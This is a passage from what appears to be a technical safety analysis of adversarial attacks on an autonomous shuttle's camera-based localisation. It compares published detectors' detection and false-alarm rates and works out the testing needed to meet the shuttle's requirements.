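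Training on attacked images can recover some of this loss. Kira and colleagues trained the two networks this way, allowing accuracy on normal validation images to fall by at most five percentage points. The share of correct matches under attack rose from zero to 47.3% for one network and 55.3% for the other. However, on two test collections with large changes in conditions, the training lowered accuracy on normal images by up to 24 points.

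More robust networks would let the shuttle use only a slightly weaker detector. If training halved the share of attacks that are effective, from 50% to 25%, the required detection rate would fall only from 98% to 96%. If that training also lowered accuracy by five points, the network would wrongly match one more normal image in every 20, whereas an attack is expected only once in 10,000 hours.

### What real detectors achieve

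Researchers have tested real detectors mostly on cameras that recognise objects, not places. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for cars driven by a single network. It compares three overlapping camera views and two successive moments to find disagreements that an attack might cause. The researchers simulated three attacks: sound waves that blur the image by disturbing the camera's stabiliser, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and small pixel changes that create ghost objects.

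The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 1,780 samples is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 0.17%, or about 60 an hour at the shuttle's 10 images a second. To show that the shuttle's detector stays within its allowance of one false alarm in 1,000 hours, testers would need 3,000 hours, or 108 million images, without one. The test also used the same three kinds of attack that the detector was trained on, and Sahu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

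Other methods did worse on the same samples. An existing neural-network detector missed about 1% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of normal images, which would be 900 false alarms an hour on the shuttle. A general anomaly detector caught every attack but also flagged 99.3% of normal images, so its true-positive rate alone would be misleading.

Sahu and colleagues also found that an intermittent attack can be dangerous. On one simulated route, blurring every eleventh image, about twice a second, reduced a car's driving score from 100 to 36. The car still completed the route but lost points for collisions or traffic violations. A detector that requires several alarms in a row could miss such an attack.

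*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, checks whether an object moves like the thing the network says it is. If the camera software labels a car as a pedestrian, the car's speed and outline reveal the error. The check detected up to 99% of attacks with printed or projected patterns and raised false alarms for at most 5% of objects. If the shuttle passes 100 objects an hour, the check could raise up to five false alarms an hour.

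When attackers designed patterns to fool both the camera software and the check, detection fell to 85.6%. Man and colleagues then added the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed, which a printed pattern can't easily change, and detection returned to 99% in simulation. In physical trials, the check caught 43 of 45 attacks, including some by attackers who knew about it. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%, so it's unclear whether the detector meets a limit of 2%.

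*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether each tracked object has the right parts in the right place, such as wheels on a car or limbs on a person. If an attack moves a pedestrian's reported position to the pavement, the check still finds the pedestrian's arms and legs in the road. It detected 99.49% of digital attacks and 94.06% of physical ones, with a false-positive rate of 1.78% in driving scenes.

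Informed attackers who could alter any pixel by any amount always escaped the check. When Muller and colleagues limited the changes to surfaces that a projector could reach in simulated streets, the check caught 10% of the attacks and another 5% failed for other reasons. With a real projector, it caught every attack that deceived the tracking software, because ambient light washed out the pattern. The researchers estimate that a projector bright enough for the attack to succeed would cost about $13,000 in dim surroundings and $375,000 in daylight.

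| Detector | Attacks flagged | False positives | Attackers who know the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues, simulation | 100% | 0% of 1,780 samples | Not tested |
| Man and colleagues | Up to 99% | Up to 5% of objects | 85.6% flagged; 99% in simulation with speed data |
| Muller and colleagues | 99.49% digital, 94.06% physical | 1.78% in driving scenes | From 0% flagged with unlimited changes to 100% with a real projector |

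The last column matters most if the limit should hold against an informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and defeated all of them by designing attacks for each one. The newer checks hold up better where an informed attacker must also fake something physical, such as a car's speed or a daylight projection. For a fair test of the shuttle's detector, the attackers should have a copy of it and whatever equipment the requirement allows. Supporting a miss rate of at most 2% at 95% confidence would take 150 attempts without a success.

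None of these detectors protects place recognition, so their rates can't be transferred to the shuttle's localiser. They also have far too many false positives for an alarm that stops the vehicle. But the robot in the Brisbane experiment could tolerate a poor detector because an alarm only made it reject a position or change speed. The shuttle could likewise use a sensitive detector if each alarm only made it ignore the camera for one update and rely on its wheel sensors and gyroscope, which add less than 2 mm of sideways error per metre.

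If the shuttle stopped only after ten rejections in a row, the detector could have a false-positive rate of about 18% per image and still cause no more than one needless stop in 1,000 hours, provided the false alarms were independent. Such a detector would stop many attacks from corrupting the shuttle's position, but any attacked image it missed could still send the shuttle to the wrong place. Every accepted camera position would therefore also have to pass a check that the attacker can't influence, such as the comparison with road markers.
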